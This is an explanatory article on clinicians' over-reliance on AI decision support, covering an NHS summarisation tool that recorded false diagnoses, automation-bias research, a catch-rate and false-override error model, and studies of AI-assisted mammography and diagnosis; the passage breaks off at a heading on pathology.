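# Over-reliance on AI in clinical decisions and clinicians' ability to catch model errors

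## How AI advice enters clinical work and what checking it means

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, alerts or interpretations. Simple forms, such as electrocardiographs that print an interpretation of the heart trace, are decades old. Newer systems mark suspicious areas on scans, and large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, suggest diagnoses, answer questions and draft notes. All these systems make mistakes, and hospitals and practices generally count on clinicians to catch them before they reach a patient. One way this fails is over-reliance, in which a clinician follows a wrong output when their own judgment or other available evidence would have been better.

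*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports a London case in which a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. His general practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that processes incoming documents and suggests codes and a summary to a human reviewer. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary from around that time left out the tonsillitis and instead listed chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed to likely angina, along with type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs and doses. It also gave the hospital an apparently made-up address, 456 Care Road, Health City.

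A medical summariser, a member of staff who condenses documents for the patient's record, reviewed this summary, although tools in Annie's regulatory class call for review by a clinician. According to the doctor who spoke for the health service, the summariser spotted the mistake and was working on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. The false diagnoses came to light when a nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis at a routine blood test and the patient said he didn't have diabetes. The doctor called the summariser's mistake a one-off human error. Another health service employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both descriptions can be true, because every reviewer makes some mistakes, and those mistakes do more harm when there are more wrong drafts to review.

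### Noticing, doubting, verifying, correcting

A wrong output becomes harmless only if somebody notices that something seems wrong, doubts the tool, checks the point against the source and corrects it, and each of these steps requires something different.

To notice an error, a reader must pay attention and know enough medicine to recognize what the output should look like. Anyone can see that "Health City" is odd, but only a reader who knows the drug will notice a slightly wrong dose of a plausible drug. If the tool leaves out a finding, nothing in the output shows that it is missing.

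Clinicians' willingness to doubt an AI's output when it conflicts with their own impression depends on how confident they are in their own judgment. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis on how family doctors use such software, cites an experiment in which physicians were more likely to accept the software's advice when they were less confident in their own diagnosis. Deferring to the software is reasonable if it is more accurate than the physician, but doing so leaves the least confident clinicians most exposed when the software is wrong.

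To verify AI advice, a clinician needs the source data (the scan, the hospital letter, the recording of the consultation, the patient) and time to review it. The study *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites human factors research in which people who verified more, for example by looking up drug references, less often acted on wrong advice. It also describes "looking-but-not-seeing", in which some participants opened enough information to tell that the advice was wrong but followed it anyway. A log showing that a clinician opened the file is therefore weak evidence that they checked the advice.

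The London error got through at the last step, correction. Correcting an error requires uninterrupted time, software that makes it hard to save the wrong version, and a way to fix the error wherever it has already spread, in this case presumably to a screening service's invitation list.

### What the tool hands over

How hard it is to check AI advice depends a good deal on the form of the output. A mark on an image, such as a box around a possible polyp or tumour, is in one respect the easiest to check, because the source is already on the screen and the clinician only has to look at the same spot again. The rest of the image is harder to check, because the clinician may look less carefully where the tool has placed no mark.

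A risk score is a number, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis. A clinician can compare it with how ill the patient seems, but only the outcomes of many patients can show whether a score of 30% should have been 15%. An individual doctor therefore has no means of catching that kind of error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis model already in hospital use whose scores had drifted away from actual risk across the whole group of patients. Nobody had detected the drift in routine use, although clinicians can recognise an outright contradiction at the bedside.

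Some tools give a diagnosis, with or without reasons. Older electrocardiographs print only the diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, describes a study in which clinicians accepted the machine's incorrect reading of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. An LLM usually gives reasons too, which clinicians can check against the patient's findings if they know enough about the disease. But the reasons also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

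A drafted document, such as a visit note, a discharge letter or a summary like Annie's, gives the clinician dozens of separate claims at once, any of which may be wrong. Many errors can't be seen without the source. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was told of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because an AI scribe had dropped the word "null" from the test result. The scribe, a tool that listens to consultations and writes the note, left a sentence that still read as correct medical English.

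### How many clinicians use these tools

Drafting and summarising are now the most common uses of AI, at least in the United States. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of those who answered the question had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports 81% use, but that figure includes the 9% who were uncertain which tools their practice offered.

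The survey covers all kinds of AI and relies on self-report, so it does not precisely measure the use of generative tools alone. However, most of the top uses involve a model writing text. Among respondents, 39% reported using AI to summarize research and standards of care, three times the 2024 share. Another 30% reported using it to write discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and 28% to summarize patients' charts. Only 17% reported using it to help with diagnosis.

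That last figure probably understates how often a model's text influences a clinical decision, since a doctor who asks for a summary of the evidence may well act on it. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes an analysis of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions. The platform's monthly US users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and diagnosis made up 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where an answer is most useful to them but they are least equipped to notice that it is wrong.

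Low trust does not seem to keep clinicians from using AI. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* describes a survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries by the publisher Elsevier. In the survey, 49% used AI for work, but only 37% called AI tools trustworthy. Of those who used AI at work, 56% used general tools such as ChatGPT frequently or always.

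### Automation bias and where the idea comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental rule of thumb, here something like "the computer is usually right".

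The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. A doctor would have made one if they had prescribed diabetes drugs to the London patient because of the summary. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks an unmarked tumour.

Automation bias is a habit, while over-reliance happens in a particular case. A doctor who signs every output unread always has the habit but over-relies only when the output is wrong. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the habit has no visible effect in 95% of cases, so researchers usually have to plant errors to study it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. Clinicians who switch off or ignore alarms run this risk, and Goddard found that researchers had studied under-reliance far more than over-reliance.

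Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, raised this concern in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", before the term existed. She pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves human operators to monitor the system and step in when it fails. People are poor at monitoring for long periods, and operators also lose the practice they need to step in.

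The term "automation bias" came out of aviation research in the 1990s. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the concept to Mosier and Linda Skitka, while Goddard credits a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which students worked on a simulated flight task. Students with an unreliable automated aid made more errors on some tasks than students with no aid, and they often followed its wrong advice despite being told that it was not fully reliable. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work together with research on complacency, in which people monitoring a dependable machine become less attentive. They traced both automation bias and complacency to people shifting their attention away from what the machine seems to be handling.

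*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011; in print 2012) applied the idea to clinical decision support in a systematic review, which Goddard's thesis covers at greater length. Most of the studies it found reported the effect in passing, and few were designed to measure it. The error rates from aviation don't transfer directly to clinical work. Mosier and colleagues found a 55% omission error rate and no commission errors in one flight study, while two of Skitka's studies found that commission errors were more common. Cockpit aids also mostly interrupt with alarms, whereas the clinical tools in the review mostly offered text to read.

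### Measuring automation bias

In the strictest method, the clinician gives one judgment before seeing the output and another afterwards. Researchers then count the cases in which the clinician changed a correct judgment to a wrong one after wrong advice. Goddard calls such a case a negative consultation and regards it as the clearest measure of automation bias, because the first answer shows that the clinician could have got the case right. In the four clinical studies she found that reported this outcome, between 6% and 11% of cases were negative consultations.

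In one experiment, 26 family doctors in England's health service each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients. For each patient, they then saw advice from software and could change their answer. The advice was right 70% of the time. After seeing it, doctors changed a wrong prescription to a correct one in 13.1% of cases and a correct one to a wrong one in 5.2%, so the share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

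The 5.2% looks small partly because it is a share of all 520 cases, or about 27. Only 156 cases came with wrong advice. If the doctors were right at first in about half of those, as they were overall, then wrong advice could have led them to change a correct answer in roughly 78 cases, and it did so in about a third of them. This estimate is rough, but a hospital would want to know how often doctors change a correct answer when the tool is wrong. A rate based on all cases also falls as the tool gets more accurate, even if the doctors' habits stay the same.

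Rosbach and colleagues applied the strict method to AI in pathology. Twenty-eight trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside the image. About 7% of the judgments went from right to wrong after faulty advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary variation between one reading and the next.

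For estimates on a scale, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the pathologist adopted the AI's estimate completely. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first one. These figures measure how much the advice influenced the expert. Whether that influence is good depends on the quality of the advice, so moving halfway towards a better estimate is an improvement.

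If a study doesn't record clinicians' first judgment, it needs a control group that works without the tool. Goddard pooled four such studies, three on electrocardiograms and one on drug orders, and found that wrong computer output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Clinicians got 231 of 427 decisions wrong (54%) with the wrong output and 172 of 407 (42%) without it. Many of the errors in the first group were therefore probably shared errors, cases that the model and the unaided clinician both get wrong, and blaming the software for all 54% would exaggerate its effect several times over.

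Comparing clinicians who receive correct advice with clinicians who receive wrong advice doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice does, because there is no unaided group as a baseline. Suppose that clinicians are right 60% of the time unaided, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The two advised groups differ by 35 points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10 points, and correct advice raised it by the other 25. The same gap would appear if wrong advice did no harm and correct advice raised accuracy from 50% to 85%. The comparison measures how much accuracy depends on the quality of the advice, which is useful to know but is different from the harm done by wrong advice. If the wrong advice also falls on the harder cases, as a real model's errors may well do, a gap will appear even among clinicians who never see the advice.

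The strict method may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary work. It makes clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the output, and Sánchez describes forming one's own hypotheses first as a mark of well-calibrated reliance. Many tools show their output at the start, as Annie did, so there is usually no first judgment to compare with. The practical measure is then the catch rate, the share of a model's errors that the clinician notices and corrects. It needs to be paired with the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the clinician replaces with a wrong answer, because a clinician who distrusts everything can have a high catch rate and still make the results worse.

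## How much a clinician's check reduces error

The catch rate and the false override rate together determine how many cases are still wrong after a clinician has reviewed the model's output. Call the model's own error rate e, the catch rate c and the false override rate f. The model gets a share e of all cases wrong, and the clinician fails to correct a share 1 − c of those. It gets the other 1 − e right, and the clinician replaces a share f of those with a wrong answer. The final error rate E is the sum of the two:

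E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without a check, E would simply equal e. The check beats the model alone only if it removes more errors than it adds:

e·c > (1 − e)·f

In an invented example, a model suggests diagnoses for 10,000 patients and gets 800 (8%) wrong. The clinicians who review them catch half of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the 9,200 correct diagnoses. They fix 400 cases and spoil 184, so 584 patients end up with a wrong diagnosis and the final error rate, E, is 5.84%. If the same clinicians are rushed and catch only 20% of the errors, they fix 160 cases and still spoil 184. E rises to 8.24%, slightly higher than the 8% error rate without review. At a catch rate of 23%, they would fix as many cases as they spoil.

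A false override rate of 2% is enough to cancel out the benefit of a 20% catch rate, because the model gives more than eleven correct answers for every wrong one.

### Why a more accurate model is harder to check

Suppose the developer cuts the model's error rate to 2% and the clinicians still wrongly override 2% of its correct answers. Among 10,000 patients, the model now makes 200 errors and gives 9,800 correct answers, 196 of which the clinicians wrongly override. To break even, they would have to catch 196 of the 200 errors, or 98%. If they still catch half, E is 2.96%. That is much lower than with the old model, but higher than the 2% that would result if the clinicians accepted every answer.

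Equivalently, a clinician's check reduces error only if the catch rate divided by the false override rate (c/f) exceeds the odds that the model is right. Those odds are 11.5 to 1 for the first model and 49 to 1 for the second, so clinicians have to be more selective about overriding a model as it improves. If they catch 50% of the second model's errors, their false override rate must stay below about 1%.

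Deferring more to the model usually lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate. If a clinician accepts everything, both rates are zero, so the final error rate E equals the model's error rate e, and the review takes time without changing anything. Over-reliance alone therefore can't make the final result worse than the model's, because only false overrides can do that. But it can make the result worse than the clinician's unaided work if the model is less accurate than the clinician.

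The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If an uncaught error does ten times the harm of a false override, a hospital should multiply the left side of the condition by ten, and the break-even catch rate for the second model falls from 98% to just under 10%. Checking a very accurate model may therefore be worthwhile when its rare errors are dangerous and most of the clinician's false overrides lead to something harmless, such as an unnecessary repeat test.

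### What the formula looks like with real clinicians

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related result about teams that keep any answer on which the clinician and the model agree. If the model is the more accurate of the two, such a team beats both its members only if the model is more often wrong than right when the team chooses the clinician's answer over the model's. They also cite work by Peng and colleagues, who showed that a rule based only on each side's overall accuracy generally can't produce such a team, so somebody has to judge case by case which of the two is right.

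They then applied their conditions to seven clinical studies. All seven used the strict method, in which clinicians answered once before seeing the AI's answer and once after. The published counts for every combination of right and wrong answers are enough to calculate e, c, f and E. The table gives these values for three of the studies: radiologists classifying knee injuries on MRI scans, clinicians rating the activity of ulcerative colitis on endoscopy videos, and endoscopists diagnosing growths in the bowel.

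| | Knee MRI | Ulcerative colitis | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate (e) | 19.8% | 20.0% | 27.1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 66% | 63% | 42% |
| False override rate (f) | 20% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Catch rate needed to break even | 81% | 41% | 15% |
| Final error rate (E) | 22.7% | 15.8% | 19.8% |
| Unaided clinician's error rate | 23.7% | 17.4% | 23.1% |

The knee and colitis studies had almost the same model error rate and catch rate, but only the colitis team made fewer errors than its model. The knee radiologists did worse than theirs because they wrongly overrode correct answers twice as often as the colitis team. The endoscopists had by far the lowest catch rate of the three groups but improved on their model the most. Ranking these checks by catch rate without considering the false override rate would put them in the wrong order.

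In three of the seven studies, the clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than both the AI and the unaided clinicians. In all three, the unaided clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and the clinicians' final decisions were less accurate than the AI's answers. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it.

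Their counts better fit a different explanation, that clinicians still overrode the AI but too often did so when it was right. In those four studies, clinicians stuck to a wrong answer against correct advice at least five times as often as they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. In the knee study, the numbers were 238 and 21. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across ten datasets, four of them medical. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, but kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong.

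Because the seven studies used the strict method, they may understate over-reliance in ordinary work. In five of them, including the knee and colitis studies, researchers also simulated the AI, so they partly chose its error rate and which cases it got wrong. The bowel study used a real system.

### Better than the clinician, worse than the model

Comparing E with the unaided clinician's error rate can give a different answer. In the knee study, radiologists made slightly fewer errors with the AI (22.7%) than without it (23.7%), so the tool helped them. But the AI alone would have made fewer still (19.8%), so their review made its output worse. A hospital needs the comparison with unaided radiologists to decide whether to give them the tool, and the comparison with the AI alone to decide whether a radiologist should make the final decision.

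Research on teams of people and AI mostly finds the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI from all fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the team did worse than its better member by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The same researchers had found both effects in 2024, in studies of mostly non-generative systems. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the human audits of their work were small, which makes the exact figures somewhat less reliable. The studies also varied widely, so the averages don't predict the result in any one clinic.

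The closest equivalent for medicine is a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, *Human-large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite it for the finding that human-LLM teams did not reliably outperform their better member. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from LLMs, cites it and another 2026 meta-analysis as showing that clinicians with an LLM outperform clinicians alone on average for several diagnostic outcomes, although the gain varies with the model, study design and type of case, and the risk of bias is substantial. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a further meta-analysis, of 52 studies in health care, which found that teams outperformed both members less often than expected.

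Individual trials show how large the gap can be:

- In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the correct kidney diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.
- The same paper gives the results of an earlier trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on the workflow. The AI alone scored 90%.
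- *RareLens* (2026) reports on a system for rare diseases that handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish. Physicians who used it managed 10.0%, and unaided physicians 0.8%.

The physicians in these results may still have had something to contribute. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with an AI assistant also scored below the best models alone. But if they had added all of their assistant's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. They knew things it had missed, and they left out many of its good suggestions.

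The trials also favour the model by mostly using written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. Clinicians at the bedside can see and ask about things that never reach the model, so some of its errors will be obvious to them. It is unclear how much this narrows the gap, since few studies measure the model alone, the clinician alone and the two together on real patients.

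### Errors that the clinician shares

A clinician who would have missed a diagnosis unaided has little basis for noticing that the model missed it too. The share of cases the model gets wrong that clinicians would get right unaided is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of its errors they can catch, however carefully they review.

Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The model is therefore wrong in 7.5% of cases, and a clinician who judged every case independently would have the right answer in 80% of those (6.0 of the 7.5 points). Any deference to the model would lower the catch rate below 80%.

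Suppose the model and the clinician made errors independently, meaning the clinician was equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model was. They would then both be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), and the ceiling would be just over 90%. The actual overlap is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as large.

In this example, clinicians who ignored the model completely would catch 80% of its errors but make all their own, so E would be their unaided 9.5%. If they could always tell whether they or the model was right, only the shared errors would remain and E would be 1.5%. A check can reduce error only in the 14% of cases where exactly one of them is wrong, so the result depends on how often the clinician chooses the right answer in those cases.

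Clinicians' errors probably overlap with the model's. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers had already explained that some inputs are harder, so even programs with different designs fail on them. Difficult medical cases have the same effect. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study which found that cancers that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. LLMs also learn from text that clinicians wrote, so they may pick up the same misleading rules of thumb.

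### How much the errors overlap

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison of clinicians and language models in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written cases from an online platform, with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and gave the same cases to five LLMs. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that an LLM missed, depending on the LLM. So physicians could usefully supply about a third of the diagnoses that a model missed.

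Judging by the study's other percentages, the 30% figure is for the most accurate of the five models. We would expect this if better models solve the easier cases first and leave harder ones among their errors. As models improve, the highest possible catch rate would then fall while the catch rate needed to break even rises. However, five models are too few to establish a trend, and all five are much weaker than current ones.

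Zöller and colleagues emphasise their more hopeful results. When a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they were less likely to name the same diagnosis than they were overall, and two LLMs agreed on a wrong answer more often than a physician and an LLM did. A clinician who has a different wrong diagnosis in mind has a reason to doubt the model's, and may order the test that settles the matter. A statistical method that pooled one physician's list with one LLM's list was also more accurate than either alone. But no physician saw a model's answer, so the study shows that the two make different enough errors for a team to gain, not that a reviewing clinician would achieve that gain. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, which would help explain why physicians missed half the diagnoses.

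The bowel study in the table shows both the overlap and the deference with a real imaging system. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time on their own, but only 52% of the time on the videos that the AI got wrong. They shared an error with the AI in 13.0% of readings, compared with the 6.3% expected if their errors were independent. That ratio is close to the one Amoei and colleagues chose for their example. After seeing the AI's wrong answer, the endoscopists abandoned 540 of their 1,494 initial right answers. They also corrected 245 of the 1,371 errors they had shared with it, perhaps because they took a second look. Such corrections mean the ceiling is not absolute, but the final catch rate in this study was 42%, still below it.

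Berger and colleagues analysed what would happen if an independent second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between a first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong, about the rate expected by chance. The first person had answered all the cases the AI got wrong correctly, so they were evidently hard but not impossible.

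Evidence on current models is limited. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) gave 150 invented primary care cases to five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and collected answers from one or two physicians per case. All five systems got the main diagnosis wrong in the same eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too. Physicians were wrong in 43% of cases overall. Eight cases is a very small sample, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes one of the systems. Some of the eight may also have had a debatable official answer, since the cases were written for the study and there were no real patients to follow up.

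### Measuring overlap before a tool goes live

Since the overlap depends on the task, the patients, the model and the clinicians, Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure it on its own cases before adopting an LLM. Their paired-error audit begins with clinicians recording a diagnosis and plan for each case without the model. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a reference answer whose standard it has set in advance. Every case falls into one of four groups:

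| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | Shared success | Model-only error |
| **Clinician wrong** | Clinician-only error | Shared error |

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model and clinicians make errors on the same cases. Two models can both be 90% accurate, while one fails on exactly the cases clinicians get wrong and the other gets those cases right. The second model and clinicians are far more useful as checks on each other.

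Before the audit, the hospital sets limits on the errors that clinicians and the model share. It might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if their errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm. If shared errors are concentrated in one kind of patient, the hospital can use the model only for other patients. It then repeats the audit with clinicians using the model. This second audit is essential because the first measures only the highest possible catch rate. Clinicians may defer to the model once they see its answer, and a model given the clinician's answer may change its own to match.

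An audit needs many cases to test for independence reliably. In the worked example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would share about seven errors per 1,000 cases, and a count that small varies a good deal by chance. Amoei and colleagues require the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit. At the example's error rates, a 1,000-case audit meets that requirement only if it finds two or fewer shared errors. They calculate that a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass just 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000.

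An audit of 1,000 cases can still be enough to reject a badly matched model. The 1.5% overlap in the example has a confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, which lies just above the limit of about 0.86%. But an audit of that size could almost never clear a well-matched model. That would take tens of thousands of cases, each with an unaided clinician's answer and an agreed reference answer, and Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after every material change to the model. Few hospitals could manage that, especially if their vendors update models often. A looser limit would require fewer cases but allow more overlap.

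Nobody has yet tried the audit in practice. Amoei and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and know of no published four-way breakdown for unaided clinicians and a fixed LLM on a hospital's own cases. Hospitals that adopt these tools therefore generally don't know the maximum catch rate their clinicians could achieve, or how far below it they fall.

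## Wrong and missing prompts in reading medical images

An AI tool that reads medical images can change where a clinician looks as well as what they conclude. If the tool has already drawn a box around one spot on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), the box may affect how thoroughly a radiologist searches the rest of the image, and so may the absence of a box.

### How a mark changes the search

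A radiologist reading a mammogram sees only a small area sharply at a time, so the eyes jump from point to point and rest on each for a fraction of a second. Researchers call these rests fixations and record them with eye trackers. A mark from an AI tool attracts fixations. It can also end the search early, since a radiologist who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss a second. If the tool marks nothing, the radiologist may assume that the image is clear and look at it only briefly.

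Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Total reading time hardly changed, so the AI shifted their attention without reducing it. They also became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, scoring 0.97 with AI and 0.93 without it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

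The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the AI marks the right places. But a cancer the AI fails to mark would lie in the part of the breast that now gets about a seventh less coverage.

### Wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice in image reading, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

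| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestions were right, all three groups were about equally accurate. A hospital that checked its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore not learn which of them could manage without it.

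The radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion, so the gap of 37 to 60 percentage points includes any help from the right suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. The scoring also counted every wrong category as an error, even if it would not have changed the patient's care.

The conditions were artificial too, because the researchers made up the AI's suggestions, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. Sánchez points out that this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. These conditions could bias the result in either direction, since frequent errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious, while the lack of consequences gives them less reason to check. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often they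 would follow it in a clinic.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* was a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience may protect better against wrong prompts here because a mark points to a spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole finding. But with only 30 readings per group, the difference between the two studies may be due to chance.

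Clinicians may follow wrong advice from people as readily as wrong advice from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. Unlike a colleague, though, an AI tool can advise on every image.

### Cancers without a mark

An AI that misses a cancer, unlike one that makes a wrong suggestion, gives the reader nothing to disagree with. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied such misses in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms (40 cancers and 20 healthy cases) while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out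 of 100 for suspicion. The AI missed 14 of the cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the healthy cases.

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

The readers' eye movements changed much less, from 0.47 fixations per second without AI to 0.44 with it on these cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying the eye-tracking results suggest that "reduced search effort" led to undetected lesions. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers probably also looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because no mark supported their suspicion.

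Surprisingly, seeing the AI's false marks helped readers clear healthy cases. Of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% without AI and 39% with it. In one such case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The AI's three marks on that mammogram had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Readers may have been reassured by such low scores.

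The researchers conclude that readers can dismiss false marks but are vulnerable when marks are missing. Both results would also follow if readers simply recalled fewer women in the second round, because they would then miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Since every reader used the AI in the second round, the study can't fully separate the AI's effect from the effect of seeing the cases again.

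Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar shift on a much larger set of 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Two radiologists each did the first reading of half the mammograms, and a third did the second reading of all of them. Two of the three then discussed any case that either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI, then again with it six weeks later. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers with AI that they had found without it, and found 16 with AI that they had missed without it.

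After seeing the AI's output, the readers changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. About two-thirds of the changes to clear were right, but the other 57 were cancers. These mistakes were more common when the signs were subtle and a second opinion would be most welcome, as with a distortion in the pattern of the breast tissue, than when the signs were obvious, as with tiny specks of calcium.

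Taib and colleagues advise vendors to tune their systems to miss fewer cancers without adding marks, because marks lengthen reading time. For a given AI, these aims conflict because a lower threshold for marking a region catches more cancers but also produces more false marks. Readers spent the least time on mammograms with no marks, a median of 25 seconds compared with 34 seconds for those with four or more, although some of the unmarked mammograms were probably easier to read anyway.

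### Time pressure and anchoring in pathology

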